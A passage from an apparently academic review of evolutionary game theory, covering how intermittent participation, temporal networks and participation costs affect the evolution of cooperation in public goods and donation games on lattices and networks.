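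## How often neighbours should play: the case for an intermediate rate

On a lattice, cooperators can survive at a lower r than in a well-mixed population because they form clusters. How often neighbours play can affect the boundary between these clusters and the surrounding defectors. Several models with fixed neighbours suggest that cooperation does best when people play often but not always.

### How clusters survive, and how defectors cut them apart

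On a square lattice, each player has four neighbours and belongs to five groups of five, one centred on herself and one on each neighbour. Suppose that r = 3.75 and everyone is active. A cooperator far from any defector puts in five units and gets back 18.75, a net payoff of 13.75. Near defectors, payoffs depend on the shape of the defectors' territory:

| Defectors among cooperators | Defector's payoff | Payoff of the cooperator next to her |
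|---|---|---|
| A single defector | 15 | 12.25 |
| A straight line one defector wide | 10.5 | 9.25 |
| A straight line two defectors wide | 6 | 8.5 |
| The straight edge of a large block | 5.25 | 8.5 |

A single defector does very well, so her neighbours copy her. But as defectors multiply, they increasingly share groups with one another. At the straight edge of a large block of defectors, a defector earns less than the cooperator facing her, so the cooperators advance. They would advance at a straight edge for any r above about 2.3.

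Defectors in a line one wide earn more than the cooperators on either side, so the line tends to thicken. Once it is two wide, the defectors earn less than the cooperators, who push the line back. Defectors can therefore persist in thin lines even when they could not hold a large territory. If the lines join, they form a net that separates the cooperators into small patches.

In *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein use local payoffs to derive the conditions under which cooperators survive as a majority in large domains, survive as a minority in small clusters, or disappear.

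### Random absence on a lattice

He and colleagues put 10,000 players on such a lattice, about half of them cooperators at the start, and make each active with probability p in every round. A group plays if at least two of its members are active. Its inactive members each receive a small payoff σ, set at 0.5 or 1, if at least one active member contributes. This money comes out of the pool, unlike a loner's income, and the active members divide what is left.

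Suppose r = 3.75, σ = 0.5, and a group has two active cooperators, one active defector and two absentees. The pool is 7.5. The absentees together take 1 of it, each active member gets about 2.17, and each cooperator nets 1.17. If the absentees had turned up and defected, each share would have been 1.5 and each cooperator would have netted 0.5.

After playing, an active player compares her total payoff with that of a random neighbour and uses the Fermi rule, with K = 0.1, to decide whether to copy the neighbour's strategy. Inactive players keep their strategies, but active neighbours can still copy them.

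As p rises from zero, the share of cooperators increases to a maximum and then falls. Below p = 0.1, cooperators cannot survive. Between 0.1 and about 0.5, more activity helps them by lowering the value of r at which the population switches from all defectors to all cooperators. Above 0.5, the r that cooperators need to survive hardly changes, but the r they need to eliminate defectors rises with p. At r = 4 and r = 4.25, too much play therefore turns a population of cooperators into a mix of cooperators and defectors.

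The range of p that leads to full cooperation widens as r increases and narrows as σ increases. The best p is also higher when σ is 1 than when it is 0.5, so players need to be active more often when absentees receive more.

In two runs with r = 3.75 and σ = 0.5, defectors first spread quickly and form large clusters, leaving cooperators in the gaps. The surviving groups of cooperators then expand. At p = 0.4, inactive players obstruct the early spread of defection, and only a few defectors remain at the end, in scattered clusters. At p = 0.8, the defectors link up into a net that divides the cooperators, and cooperation settles at a lower level.

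The straight line of defectors helps to explain the difference. With σ = 0.5, the average payoffs of active players are as follows:

| Participation rate p | Defector in a line one wide | Cooperator next to the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 9.25 |
| 0.8 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 7.0 |

The advantage shifts from the defector to the cooperator when p falls below about 0.72. So a strand of defectors can sustain itself at p = 0.8, but at p = 0.4 the cooperators beside it usually earn more and break it up. This calculation gives only a rough idea of where the net should disappear, because payoffs vary a lot from round to round and real boundaries are seldom straight.

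When activity is very low, He and colleagues point out, payoffs differ little and players seldom learn from one another. Payments to absentees also use up much of the pool. If one cooperator and one defector turn up, the three absentees take 1.5 of the 3.75 in the pool. The cooperator nets 0.125, while each absentee gets 0.5. An active cooperator may then copy an inactive defector who earned more.

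At p = 1, raising the noise in imitation, K, steadily reduces cooperation. At p = 0.25 and p = 0.5, with r = 3.75 and σ = 0.5, raising K can increase it. Inactivity therefore helps cooperators more when imitation is noisier.

A larger share of cooperators does not guarantee a higher average payoff. If everyone cooperates at p = 0.4, the population earns about 35 percent of what it would earn if everyone cooperated at p = 1, because many players are absent and some groups have too few members to play. A population that always plays earns the same amount when about 35 percent of its members cooperate, so constant play gives a lower average payoff than full cooperation at p = 0.4 only if it pushes cooperation below that level.

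### When neighbours are active at the same time

People who live near each other tend to be awake at the same time. In a second version of their model, He and colleagues divide time into days of 24 steps and delay each player's activity according to her distance from a reference point. At any moment, nearly everyone in one region may be active while distant regions are idle, and the active region moves across the lattice over the day.

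When neighbours are active at the same times, cooperators survive from about r = 3.62 if σ = 0.5, and from about r = 3.75 if σ = 1, whatever the value of p. They can take over even at p below 0.1, where random absence would eliminate them, because players who are seldom active still have partners when they play. Above the threshold, cooperation generally falls as p increases, so the best rate in this case can be quite low.

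The daily cycle also changes the shape of the clusters. While a region is active, cooperators at the edge of a cluster spread outwards in cross-shaped patterns. When their neighbours begin to drop out, defectors exploit these exposed cooperators and remove them. This leaves a more compact cluster with smoother edges, and cooperators do well along a straight edge.

He and colleagues illustrate this with one run at p = 0.6, which reaches about 55 percent cooperators, and one at p = 0.1, which reaches full cooperation. But r is 3.75 in the first and 4 in the second, so the difference in cooperation is not due to p alone.

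Johnson and Smirnov also find that timing can help cooperators. In their model, players of a prisoner's dilemma have time slots as well as places. Cooperators spread even at settings where they could not evolve with spatial structure alone. They take over less often when players update by comparing themselves with one other player, or when everyone updates at once.

### What changes along with the frequency of play

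These results combine the effect of playing less often with the effect of playing in smaller groups. In the model of He and colleagues, a lower p also makes groups smaller, which raises the return on a contribution. At r = 3.75 and p = 0.4, the higher return favours cooperators even without clusters. In a well-mixed population with groups drawn from five people, contributing would gain a player 0.37 on average before the payments to absentees, and 0.21 after them if half the population cooperated. At p = 0.8, contributing would lower a player's payoff in such a population, so cooperators there depend on having fixed neighbours.

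Group size also explains the reversal at the thin line of defectors. Across the five groups each belongs to, a defector in the line and the cooperator beside it have the same total number of other contributors. Apart from the payments to absentees, their payoffs differ only by what the cooperator gains or loses on its own contribution, which depends on how many people share the pool.

Inactive players also keep their strategies, so neither a cooperator on the edge of a cluster nor a defector can be converted while inactive. He and colleagues note that in earlier studies of random participation in the prisoner's dilemma, participation affected only the games, not how players updated their strategies.

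Two-player games remove the effect of group size. In the donation game on a lattice where each player has four neighbours, a defector in a line of defectors one player wide has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b when everyone plays. The cooperator next to her has three and earns 3b − 4c. If each player takes part at random with probability p, every active player's average payoff is multiplied by p, so the cooperator earns more on average than the defector only when b is greater than 4c, whatever the value of p. Random absence can therefore help the cooperator only by making payoffs vary or by weakening selection.

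Cooperation in two-player games can nevertheless peak when neighbours interact at an intermediate rate. He and colleagues cite *Interaction stochasticity supports cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma* (2008), by Chen, Fu and Wang, as an earlier example, and extend the idea to groups in their own work.

Some of the benefit may come from randomness rather than from playing less. *Stochastic interactions increase cooperation in a spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bausch, 2015) keeps the total number of interactions per round constant and finds more cooperation when players meet a random selection of their neighbours than when they always meet the same ones. In *Stochastic Heterogeneous Interaction Promotes Cooperation in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Zhu and Wei (2014) give each pair of neighbours its own probability of playing. This also raises cooperation considerably on a lattice, and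 the effect persists with eight neighbours instead of four and on scale-free networks. Unlike Bausch's comparison, their model varies how often pairs play as well as how much the probabilities differ between pairs.

### Limits on games, partners and time

A player with hundreds of acquaintances probably cannot meet all of them in one round. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and Moreno (2011), in *Cooperation in scale-free networks with limited associative capacities*, therefore have each player choose at most k* of her neighbours at random in each round of a donation game. Their networks have 4,000 players with four neighbours on average, but a few hubs have far more.

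Cooperators are most likely to take over with no limit when b/c is low. At higher b/c, an intermediate limit improves their chances, and the best limit, k*, rises as b/c falls. Limits of 10 or fewer always do worse than no limit.

Players can also play more than k* games per round, because two neighbours play if either chooses the other. Players with fewer than k* neighbours choose all of them, so a link can go unused only if both players have more than k* neighbours. The limit therefore mostly reduces the number of games between hubs. By Poncela and colleagues' approximation, a hub with 100 neighbours and a limit of 20 still plays about 96 games per round.

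Poncela and colleagues trace the optimum to the cost of cooperating. A cooperator with many defecting neighbours loses c in each game with them, so extra games can lower her payoff. They check this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector facing a cooperator earns b, and everyone else earns nothing, so a cooperator never loses by playing another game. In this version the optimum disappears, and cooperation increases with k* until it levels off well below the size of the largest hub.

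In reality, links come and go. In *Evolution of cooperation on temporal networks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) use records of who was near whom at a scientific conference, in a French office and at a French high school in two different years. They divide each record into time windows and draw a network for each window. Players play g rounds on each network, revising their strategies after every round, and then move to the next network. The paper compares these changing networks with a static one that contains every link in the record.

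Changing networks usually produce more cooperation than static ones over a wide range of g. The exception is when g is small and the network changes before clusters can form. Li and colleagues use this exception to explain an earlier finding that changing contacts favour selfish behaviour, which came from a model with only one game per network.

To compare the networks, they measure turnover, which is the number of links that appear or disappear between one network and the next, divided by the number present in at least one of the two. If A–B and B–C become B–C and C–D, turnover is two thirds. Cooperation does best when turnover is intermediate. When turnover is high, clusters break up. In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2016) suggest that dense networks that change slowly let defectors exploit cooperators.

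This optimum differs from the one He and colleagues find. On their lattice, neighbours stay the same and players drop in and out between rounds. In Li and colleagues' model, partners change, but players may play hundreds of consecutive games with their current ones. A short time window reduces the number of partners a player has at once without necessarily reducing how long she plays with them. The result supports having fewer partners at a time, provided they don't change too quickly.

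The same holds for groups. In *Strategy evolution on temporal hypergraphs* (2023), players belong to groups that change over time, and cooperation increases with the number of rounds before each change. Rapid change disrupts newly formed clusters. With 100 rounds between changes, every artificial changing network in the comparison does better than its static counterpart.

Uneven timing can cancel part of the benefit. Human contacts tend to be bursty, with intense activity followed by long lulls. When Li and colleagues shuffled the participants and times in their records to remove the bursts, cooperation generally rose. They argue that cooperators who are active at different times find it harder to form stable clusters, which agrees with the advantage of shared hours on the lattice. The order of interactions can also matter. Meng, McAvoy and Li (2025), in *Promoting collective cooperation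 through temporal interactions*, find that cooperation benefits most when hubs take part in later interactions.

In *Limitation of time promotes cooperation in structured collaboration systems* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues model two-player games that take up time and find more cooperation when everyone's time for collaboration is equally limited. They confirmed this in a series of experiments with more than 1,400 participants. The experiments are the most direct support from human behaviour for the idea that less interaction can be better, but they concern an equal limit on everyone's time rather than random absence. They do not show that human cooperation peaks at a particular value of p, or that the participants behaved like the imitators in the models.

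### Where the intermediate optimum disappears

He and colleagues repeated their random-absence simulations on other networks with an average of four neighbours. At r = 4, they found no intermediate optimum on random networks or on small-world networks, which have many local links and a few long-distance ones, because frequent play did not reduce cooperation on either.

They attribute the optimum on the lattice partly to its lack of clustering, meaning that no two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other. This cannot be the whole reason, because a large random network with four neighbours per player has almost no clustering either. They also suggest, more convincingly, that a net of defectors can isolate patches of cooperators more easily on a lattice than in random and small-world networks, where short paths connect distant regions.

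Cooperation collapsed on scale-free networks. An inactive player receives σ from every group that has an active cooperator. When σ = 0.5, this total is at most 2.5 on the lattice but can reach 50.5 for a hub with 100 neighbours. Active neighbours can copy an inactive player, so a defecting hub can get a high payoff and influence its neighbours without taking part. The result depends heavily on giving inactive players a separate payoff for every group they belong to.

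In *Dynamic instability of cooperation due to diverse activity patterns*, hubs cause trouble for a different reason. Inactive players there can still lose their strategies, and active neighbours play against them anyway. Absence therefore offers a cooperator no protection. The rules differ as follows:

| Model | Can active neighbours benefit from an inactive cooperator? | Can an inactive player change strategy? | Can others copy her? |
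|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| *Dynamic instability of cooperation due to diverse activity patterns* | Yes | Yes | No |

An active cooperating hub normally has a high payoff and many followers. If she is inactive for a round, her payoff drops to zero and a defecting neighbour can take her place. Defection then spreads quickly through her followers, while cooperators need time to form clusters again.

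When well-connected players are also the most active, cooperation is higher than usual between these collapses because many defectors with few neighbours are often inactive and cannot spread. Over time, these gains roughly offset the losses from the collapses. On random networks, which have no large hubs, varied activity leaves average cooperation about the same or slightly higher. *Dynamic instability* therefore gives no general reason to prefer occasional play, though it does support keeping cooperating hubs active on scale-free networks. A later paper, *From degree-correlated to payoff-correlated activity for an optimal resolution of social dilemmas* (2016), links activity to payoffs instead of the number of neighbours, which helps to prevent system-wide collapses.

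More activity is better throughout in a model by Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Network Modelling with Power-law Activating Patterns and Its Evolutionary Dynamics*. Players alternate between active and inactive periods, most of them short and a few very long. Only active players play, revise their strategies or pass them on. For a donation game among N players with k neighbours each, cooperation has the advantage if

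b/c > (N − 2) / (N[1 − (1 − p)^k]/k − 2),

where p is here the share of time that players are active in the long run. With N = 1,000 and k = 4, the required ratio is 4.0 at p = 1, 4.3 at p = 0.5, 6.9 at p = 0.2 and 11.9 at p = 0.1. Absence does little harm until it becomes very common, but it never lowers the requirement.

In simulations by Zeng and colleagues on four real networks, including one of dolphins and one of Twitter users, more activity also made cooperation easier. On artificial networks with 12 or 16 neighbours per player, cooperators often succeeded at lower ratios than the formula requires, so the formula may overstate the damage to cooperation.

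Their games are for two players, so absence cannot raise the return on a contribution. Selection is also weak, so small payoff differences along a boundary have little influence. They also measure success differently. They compare the chance that a single cooperator takes over with the chance that a single defector does, whereas He and colleagues start with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors and count the cooperators at the end. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) note in *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation* that these two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same kind of network.

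The 2026 paper also shows that the best network for cooperation depends on how many links are active at once. When 30 percent are active, a single cooperator needs a lower b/c on a scale-free network than on one where everyone has the same number of neighbours. At 70 percent, it needs a higher b/c on the scale-free network. The switch happens at a lower percentage when each set of links lasts longer.

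More encounters can increase altruism if their number is random. In one model, players on a ring each start P encounters per generation with randomly chosen neighbours and donate to those who carry a similar visible tag. In simulations with b/c = 10, donations become more common as P increases to 9, drop sharply at 10, and then start to rise again. In one comparison with 90 players, 32 percent of encounters led to a donation at P = 9 and 11 percent at P = 12.

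The drop occurs when P equals b/c, and again at multiples of b/c. When P is below b/c, receiving one donation more than covers the cost of giving P donations, which may be why a few lucky encounters are enough to keep donors competitive. When every player met each of her two neighbours equally often, about 5 percent of encounters led to a donation, and the number of encounters made no noticeable difference.

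## What a cost of taking part does

If taking part costs nothing, a population in which everyone defects earns nothing but also loses nothing by continuing to play. But meetings take time, and people may have to travel to them or pay to get in. With such a cost, the defectors take a loss in every game, so they lose more the more often they play.

### Three kinds of cost

Papers on participation costs model three kinds: a fee for each game that takes place, a fee for showing up even if the partner stays away, and a cost of keeping a link to a neighbour in every round, whether or not the two play. *Cooperation in costly-access environments* (Pérez-Martínez, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2022) studies the fee for showing up, and gives transport, entry charges and time as examples. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (Masuda, 2007)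 considers the effort of building and maintaining contact with each neighbour. The three costs differ only when players can be absent.

### When play starts to lose money

Let f be a fee per game, which cooperators and defectors both pay. In the donation game with a share x of cooperators, the average payoff per game is then

x(b − c) − f.

The average payoff is zero when x = f/(b − c), the break-even share of cooperators. With b = 3, c = 1 and f = 0.2, the average is 2x − 0.2 and the break-even share is 10 percent. A player gains 1.6 per game on average when 90 percent cooperate, and loses 0.2 per game when nobody does.

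Without a fee, a population that always plays and one in which players attend half the time eventually earn the same total. With a fee this is no longer true. Suppose both start with 90 percent cooperators in a well-mixed population. Their total earnings per member, after fees, are as follows:

| Units of time | 4.4 | 9 | 23 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always playing (p = 1) | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 | −5.4 | −15.4 |
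| Attending half the time (p = 0.5) | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.1 | −0.4 |

When taking part has a cost, constant play does lasting harm even in the simplest model. The population that always plays does best at first. After 4.4 units of time, cooperators make up only 10 percent of it, and from then on it loses money. By 23 units it has lost everything it gained. The other population goes through the same sequence four times as slowly, so it also ends up losing money, but at 0.05 per unit of time instead of 0.2.

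By the same reasoning, the break-even share in a public goods game is f/(r − 1). The contrast can be greater in this game because absence can also change which strategy wins. In the earlier example with five invitations and r = 3, a population that always attends ends up with only defectors and loses 0.2 per round, while one that attends half the time ends up with only cooperators and earns 0.84 after fees.

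Playing less often limits the losses in the donation game only if players pay per game. Suppose again that each player is active with probability p and that a game needs both partners:

| Kind of cost (f = 0.2) | Average payoff per round | Break-even share at p = 1 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per game | p²[x(b − c) − f] | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fee for showing up | p²x(b − c) − pf | 10% | 20% | 100% |
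| Cost of keeping a link | p²x(b − c) − f | 10% | 40% | Never breaks even |

If players pay each time they show up, those who attend half the time find a partner on only half of their visits, so each game costs them twice as much. If they pay to keep the link, they also pay when they are absent. Random absence can then turn a profitable game into a losing one.

### When the fee changes who wins

None of these costs changes how well cooperators do relative to defectors, as long as both pay equally often. This holds even if the population loses money in every game.

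Fees begin to matter when some players play more games than others. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009) prove this in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* for players who add up their payoffs from all their neighbours. Adding a constant to every payoff changes the difference between two players' totals by that constant times the difference in their numbers of neighbours. A fee of f is the same as adding −f, so it lowers the total of a player with 100 neighbours by 96f more than that of a player with four. On a lattice, everyone has the same number of neighbours, so the fee lowers every total equally. If players compare their average payoffs per neighbour instead, the fee cancels out on any network.

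The number of games a player takes part in depends on her position in the network in this example, but it can also depend on her strategy. *Participation costs can suppress the evolution of upstream reciprocity* (Peña, Pestelacci and colleagues, 2011) studies players who help someone because a third person has helped them. Each act of help is a donation game in which giver and receiver both pay the fee. Defectors receive help but never give it, so they take part in fewer games than cooperators.

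Each time a cooperator receives help and passes it on, she takes part in two games and gains b − c − 2f. This is negative if f is greater than (b − c)/2, which is 1 when b = 3 and c = 1. Peña and colleagues find that above that level, this form of cooperation disappears in every population structure they try. Smaller fees also make it harder for cooperators to spread. Even without a fee, they can spread only if their help reaches other cooperators more often than it would by chance. If a fixed share of all help goes to players of the giver's own type and the rest goes to players at random, that share must exceed (c + f)/(b − f). For the same b and c, this is 33 percent without a fee, 43 percent when f = 0.2 and 100 percent when f = 1.

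Defectors can exploit cooperators only by playing, but a fee for each game hurts defectors more only if they play more games than cooperators. Here cooperators play more, so they lose more to fees.

### A fee per game is a loner's payoff in another form

Fees also matter when players can stay out, because someone who stays out doesn't pay. In the optional game of Szabó and Hauert, nobody pays a fee, but a loner and her would-be partner each receive a small payoff σ. These two descriptions are closely related. Pérez-Martínez and colleagues point out that subtracting σ from every entry of the payoff table turns the loner's income into a fee per game. With σ = 0.2, b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs change like this:

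| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 → 1.8 | −1 → −1.2 | 0.2 → 0 |
| Defect | 3 → 2.8 | 0 → −0.2 | 0.2 → 0 |
| Stay out | 0.2 → 0 | 0.2 → 0 | 0.2 → 0 |

Every payoff falls by 0.2, so the differences between strategies stay the same. A player who takes part gives up what she could have had outside, and her choice is the same whether this is called a fee or lost income. Results about loners therefore also apply to games with a fee, and vice versa.

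The same correspondence holds in group games. In *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, also by Szabó and Hauert, only loners survive if r is less than 1 + σ, because a loner then earns more than a member of a group of only cooperators. If players instead pay a fee f to take part, each member of such a group earns r − 1 − f, which is negative when r is less than 1 + f.

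The equivalence holds only if everyone has the same number of neighbours, for the reason Luthi and colleagues give. A loner with 100 neighbours who receives 0.2 for each has an income of 20, which may tempt her neighbours to copy her. In the version with a fee, she has nothing. The equivalence also holds only if players pay the fee for each game they actually play. If they pay for showing up, someone whose partner stays away loses 0.2 while the partner loses nothing, and adding a constant to everyone's payoff can't remove that difference.

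With a fee of 0.2 per game, a cooperator averages 3x − 1.2 if a share x of the other participants cooperate, so she does better to stay out when x is below 40 percent. A defector averages 3x − 0.2 and does better to stay out only when x is below about 7 percent. Between those shares, cooperators lose by playing while defectors still gain. As x falls, a cooperator who watches her own payoff will therefore leave long before a defector has reason to, and well before the participants' average payoff turns negative at 10 percent.

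### How fees weaken hubs

In 2005 Santos and Pacheco reported that cooperation does much better on scale-free networks than on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Participation was free in their model. Sułkowski's 2005 bachelor's thesis at the University of Warsaw and Masuda's 2007 paper independently showed that costly links reduce this benefit.

The advantage of a hub comes from the number of games it plays. Take a cooperating hub with 100 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, and compare it with a defecting neighbour who has four neighbours, two of them cooperators. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, their total payoffs are:

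| Fee per game | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating hub | 50 | 30 | 10 | −10 |
| Defecting neighbour | 6 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

Without a fee, the neighbour earns three times as much per game as the hub but far less in total, so she copies the hub and starts cooperating, which raises the hub's earnings further. A defecting hub may earn even more at first, but its neighbours then copy it and it soon has nobody left to exploit. Hubs therefore tend to keep cooperating once they start. But this depends on games being profitable on average. In this example, if the fee is above about 0.46, the hub ends up with less than its neighbour and may copy her instead.

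Masuda simulated 5,000 players with eight neighbours on average. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector facing a cooperator earned a temptation payoff T greater than 1, and all other payoffs were zero before the fee. Players added up their payoffs and copied more successful neighbours, with a probability that rose with the payoff difference. When everyone had exactly eight neighbours, the fee had no effect on cooperation. On scale-free networks the results fell into three ranges:

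| Fee f | Who earns more | What happens to cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.24 | Players with many neighbours | Scale-free networks strongly favour it |
| About 0.24 to 2 | Players with few neighbours | The advantage shrinks, and is gone at f = 1 |
| Above about 2 | Players with few neighbours | It stays near its starting level for a very long time |

At f = 0.3, scale-free networks still had more cooperators than regular ones when T was at most 1.4. At f = 0.6, they did only when T was at most 1.1.

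When fees are very high, about half the players still cooperate after 5,000 generations, but this should not count as a success for cooperation, because half cooperated at the start. Players with few neighbours lose the least, whatever their strategy, so they have little reason to change it. Some kept their initial strategies for more than 300,000 generations. Masuda expects cooperation to decline eventually.

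Masuda also got much the same results with donation-game payoffs, and weaker ones in the snowdrift game. The simulations had only unconditional cooperators and defectors on fixed networks, and nobody could refuse to play. Masuda notes that with very high fees, players who could cut their links would have to cut all of them.

#### A sudden collapse

Cooperation need not decline gradually as the cost rises. *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* (Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi, 2025) uses the same payoffs on scale-free networks of 10,000 players with four neighbours on average. The cost of each link is deducted from both players' payoffs. Players imitate by the Fermi rule with very little noise, and switch strategy by mistake in about one update in a thousand.

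With T = 1.1, nearly everyone cooperates as long as a link costs less than about 0.58. Just above that, cooperation drops abruptly to a much lower level, at which cooperators and defectors coexist. An approximation that tracks pairs of neighbours gives a critical cost of 0.59, but it predicts almost total defection above that point. When T is larger, cooperation collapses at a lower cost.

At a cost of 0.58, two cooperators still gain 0.42 each from every game, so the collapse happens while full cooperation is still well worthwhile. Masuda saw the advantage of scale-free networks disappear at a similar cost for T = 1.1, although those networks were denser and the imitation rule was different.

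Near the critical cost, hubs cause the population to switch back and forth between almost full cooperation and coexistence. If a cooperating hub defects by mistake, its high payoff leads neighbours to copy it and defection spreads. As the number of defectors grows, the hub has fewer cooperators to exploit, its advantage fades, and cooperators can recover. In larger populations these switches occur over a narrower range of costs, but Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi found that the average time between them does not grow with population size. A switch therefore seems to need only a few mistakes in the right places, since we would expect the time to grow if it required thousands of independent mistakes.

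### Paying to show up

In the models of Masuda and of Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi, players have to pay whatever the cost. Pérez-Martínez and colleagues let them stay out, but charge anyone who shows up, even if the partner does not. With c = 1, the payoffs to the player choosing the row are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − 1 − f | −1 − f | −f |
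| Defect | b − f | −f | −f |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a well-mixed population, everyone ends up staying out, whatever the value of b. Defectors earn more than cooperators and replace them. Once cooperators are scarce, defectors no longer earn enough to cover the fee, and players who stay out replace the defectors.

Optional games between pairs also end with only loners when the fee is due per game, but the game is then easier to restart. A few cooperators among loners pay nothing until they meet one another, and then they gain. If they have to pay for showing up, they lose the fee whenever their partner is absent. In a population of only cooperators and loners, where x is the share of cooperators, each cooperator earns x(b − 1) − f on average. This is positive only if x is greater than f/(b − 1), which is the break-even share again. With b = 3 and f = 0.2, cooperators need to make up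 more than 10 percent of the population to gain from showing up, so a few of them cannot restart the game.

In a small population, chance can produce a worse outcome. If b is greater than 1 + f, cooperators may become so common for a while that the last player who stays out disappears. Players then have nobody to copy who stays out, so the game is in effect compulsory. Defectors take over and keep paying the fee, although they get nothing in return.

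#### What neighbours change

Fixed neighbours give cooperators a chance. Pérez-Martínez and colleagues placed 10,000 players on random networks with four neighbours each and began with equal numbers of cooperators, defectors and players who stay out. They used the Fermi rule with K = 0.1 and found three ranges:

| Result | f = 0.1 | f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone always stays out | b below 1.4 | b below 2.2 |
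| Any one of the three strategies can take over | b from 1.4 to about 4.2 | b from 2.2 to about 4.2 |
| All three coexist | b above about 4.2 | b above about 4.2 |

The fee raises the lower threshold but does not change the upper one, and comparing neighbours' earnings explains why. When two neighbouring cooperators are otherwise surrounded by players who stay out, each pays the fee for four games but plays only one, so she earns b − 1 − 4f. She earns more than a player who stays out if b is greater than 1 + 4f, which is 1.4 for a fee of 0.1 and 2.2 for a fee of 0.3. Below this value, pairs of cooperators earn less than the players around them and disappear.

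Coexistence requires cooperators at the edge of a cluster to hold out against defectors. A cooperator with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours earns 2b − 4 − 4f. A neighbouring defector with no other cooperator next to it earns b − 4f. Both pay 4f, so the cooperator earns more when b is greater than 4, whatever the fee. Noise in imitation raises this threshold to about 4.2. A cost of taking part thus makes it harder for cooperators to attract people into the game but does not change their contest with defectors inside it.

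Between the two thresholds, the population goes through cycles. Cooperators spread among those who stay out, defectors spread among cooperators, and then players leave again. The cycles end when one strategy dies out. If cooperators die out first, everyone eventually stays out. If those who stay out die out first, everyone eventually defects, and if defectors die out first, everyone cooperates. A higher b does not reliably help, because when cooperators spread faster, defectors can also have more of them to exploit.

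Even the size of the network can determine which strategy dies out first. At b = 2.7 and f = 0.1, without noise in imitation, most runs with 10,000 players ended after the cooperators had died out. With a million players, the cooperators nearly always survived that stage, and the players who stay out disappeared more often.

On scale-free networks with a fee of 0.1, again without noise, there is a further range, with b above about 5, where nearly everyone cooperates. A cooperating hub is safe in this range if it has more cooperating neighbours than any of its defecting neighbours has neighbours in total. Masuda's results suggest that this advantage should depend on the fee being small. At 0.1 per neighbour, a hub with 100 neighbours pays 10 per round. If b is 5, three cooperating neighbours more than cover this, ignoring the cost of cooperating. With a higher fee, the hub would need many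 more cooperating neighbours to cover it.

### A cost can protect a game or empty it

An entry fee makes a bad game even worse, but it can also discourage defectors from joining a good one. Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation in costly institutions exhibits Red Queen and Black Queen*, models players in groups of five who each choose between a public goods game with an entry fee and one without. A defector who enters the costly game gains only if enough cooperators are there, and otherwise loses the fee. Defectors therefore mostly choose the free game while there are few cooperators.

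This lets cooperation start in the costly game when r exceeds 1 + f, which is about 1.4 at the fee of 0.398 in the main example. Cooperation does not develop in the free game at such a low r. But players' average payoff stays close to zero, because defectors follow the cooperators into the costly game, and the shares of the strategies may rise and fall in cycles without anyone benefiting. Payoffs start to improve only when r reaches about 2, where cooperation also develops in the free game.

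On a lattice, when r is low, cooperation is most common at a fee of roughly r − 1. This is the entire gain for each member of a fully cooperating group, so cooperators keep almost none of the benefit. In a well-mixed population, when r is high, a large fee reduces cooperation because more people choose the free game, where larger groups make it easier for defectors to exploit contributors.

The protection comes from having an alternative. A defector in a free game without contributors earns nothing, the same as a player who stays out. If both games charge the same fee, everyone pays it, so it keeps nobody away from either game. Salahshour notes that one can then subtract the fee from everybody's basic income.

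An experiment with people gives some idea of how readily a cost reduces participation. Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026), in *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, had 76 groups of five play a public goods game for 25 rounds. Each player received 10 units per round and chose how much to contribute, and the experimenters doubled the pool. In some groups everyone got an equal share. In the others, players could vote to give the pool to those who had contributed at least the average, to those who had contributed no more than the average, or to everyone equally. Voting cost 0, 1 or 3 units:

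| | No voting | Voting free | Voting costs 1 | Voting costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 3.88 | 6.99 | 6.44 | 5.12 |
| Abstentions | – | 2.4% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| Average return from the pool, after voting costs | 7.76 | 13.98 | 12.16 | 8.47 |

In the model that Salahshour and colleagues built before their experiment, a small voting cost could help by discouraging votes that reward low contributors, but this did not happen in the experiment. Fewer people voted, and those who did still mostly rewarded high contributors. When voting cost 3 units, groups contributed more than groups without a vote, but their return was not clearly higher.

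The cost of voting gave players a reason to abstain. In rounds where some members of a group voted and others abstained, abstainers received 3.48 units less from the pool than voters when voting was free. When voting cost 3 units, abstainers received 1.84 units more than voters after costs. In groups that had to pay to vote, abstention increased more after rounds in which abstainers had done better.

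Voting in this experiment had a cost, but everybody had to play the game itself. Someone who abstained could still receive a share of the pool, whereas a player who stays out of a donation game gives up any gains from it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people withdraw from a useful activity when it costs them something and others will keep it going, but weaker evidence about how many would leave a game if that meant giving up its benefits.

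## The option to stay out of a one-shot game

In the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote about hunters who can catch a stag only as a group, although any of them could go off alone and catch a hare. Hauert and colleagues use this example to add a third strategy to the public goods game. A loner declines every invitation and lives on a small fixed income σ, like the hare hunter. Her income must satisfy

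0 < σ < r − 1.

A loner earns more than the members of a group of defectors, who earn nothing, but less than the members of a group of cooperators, who earn r − 1 each.

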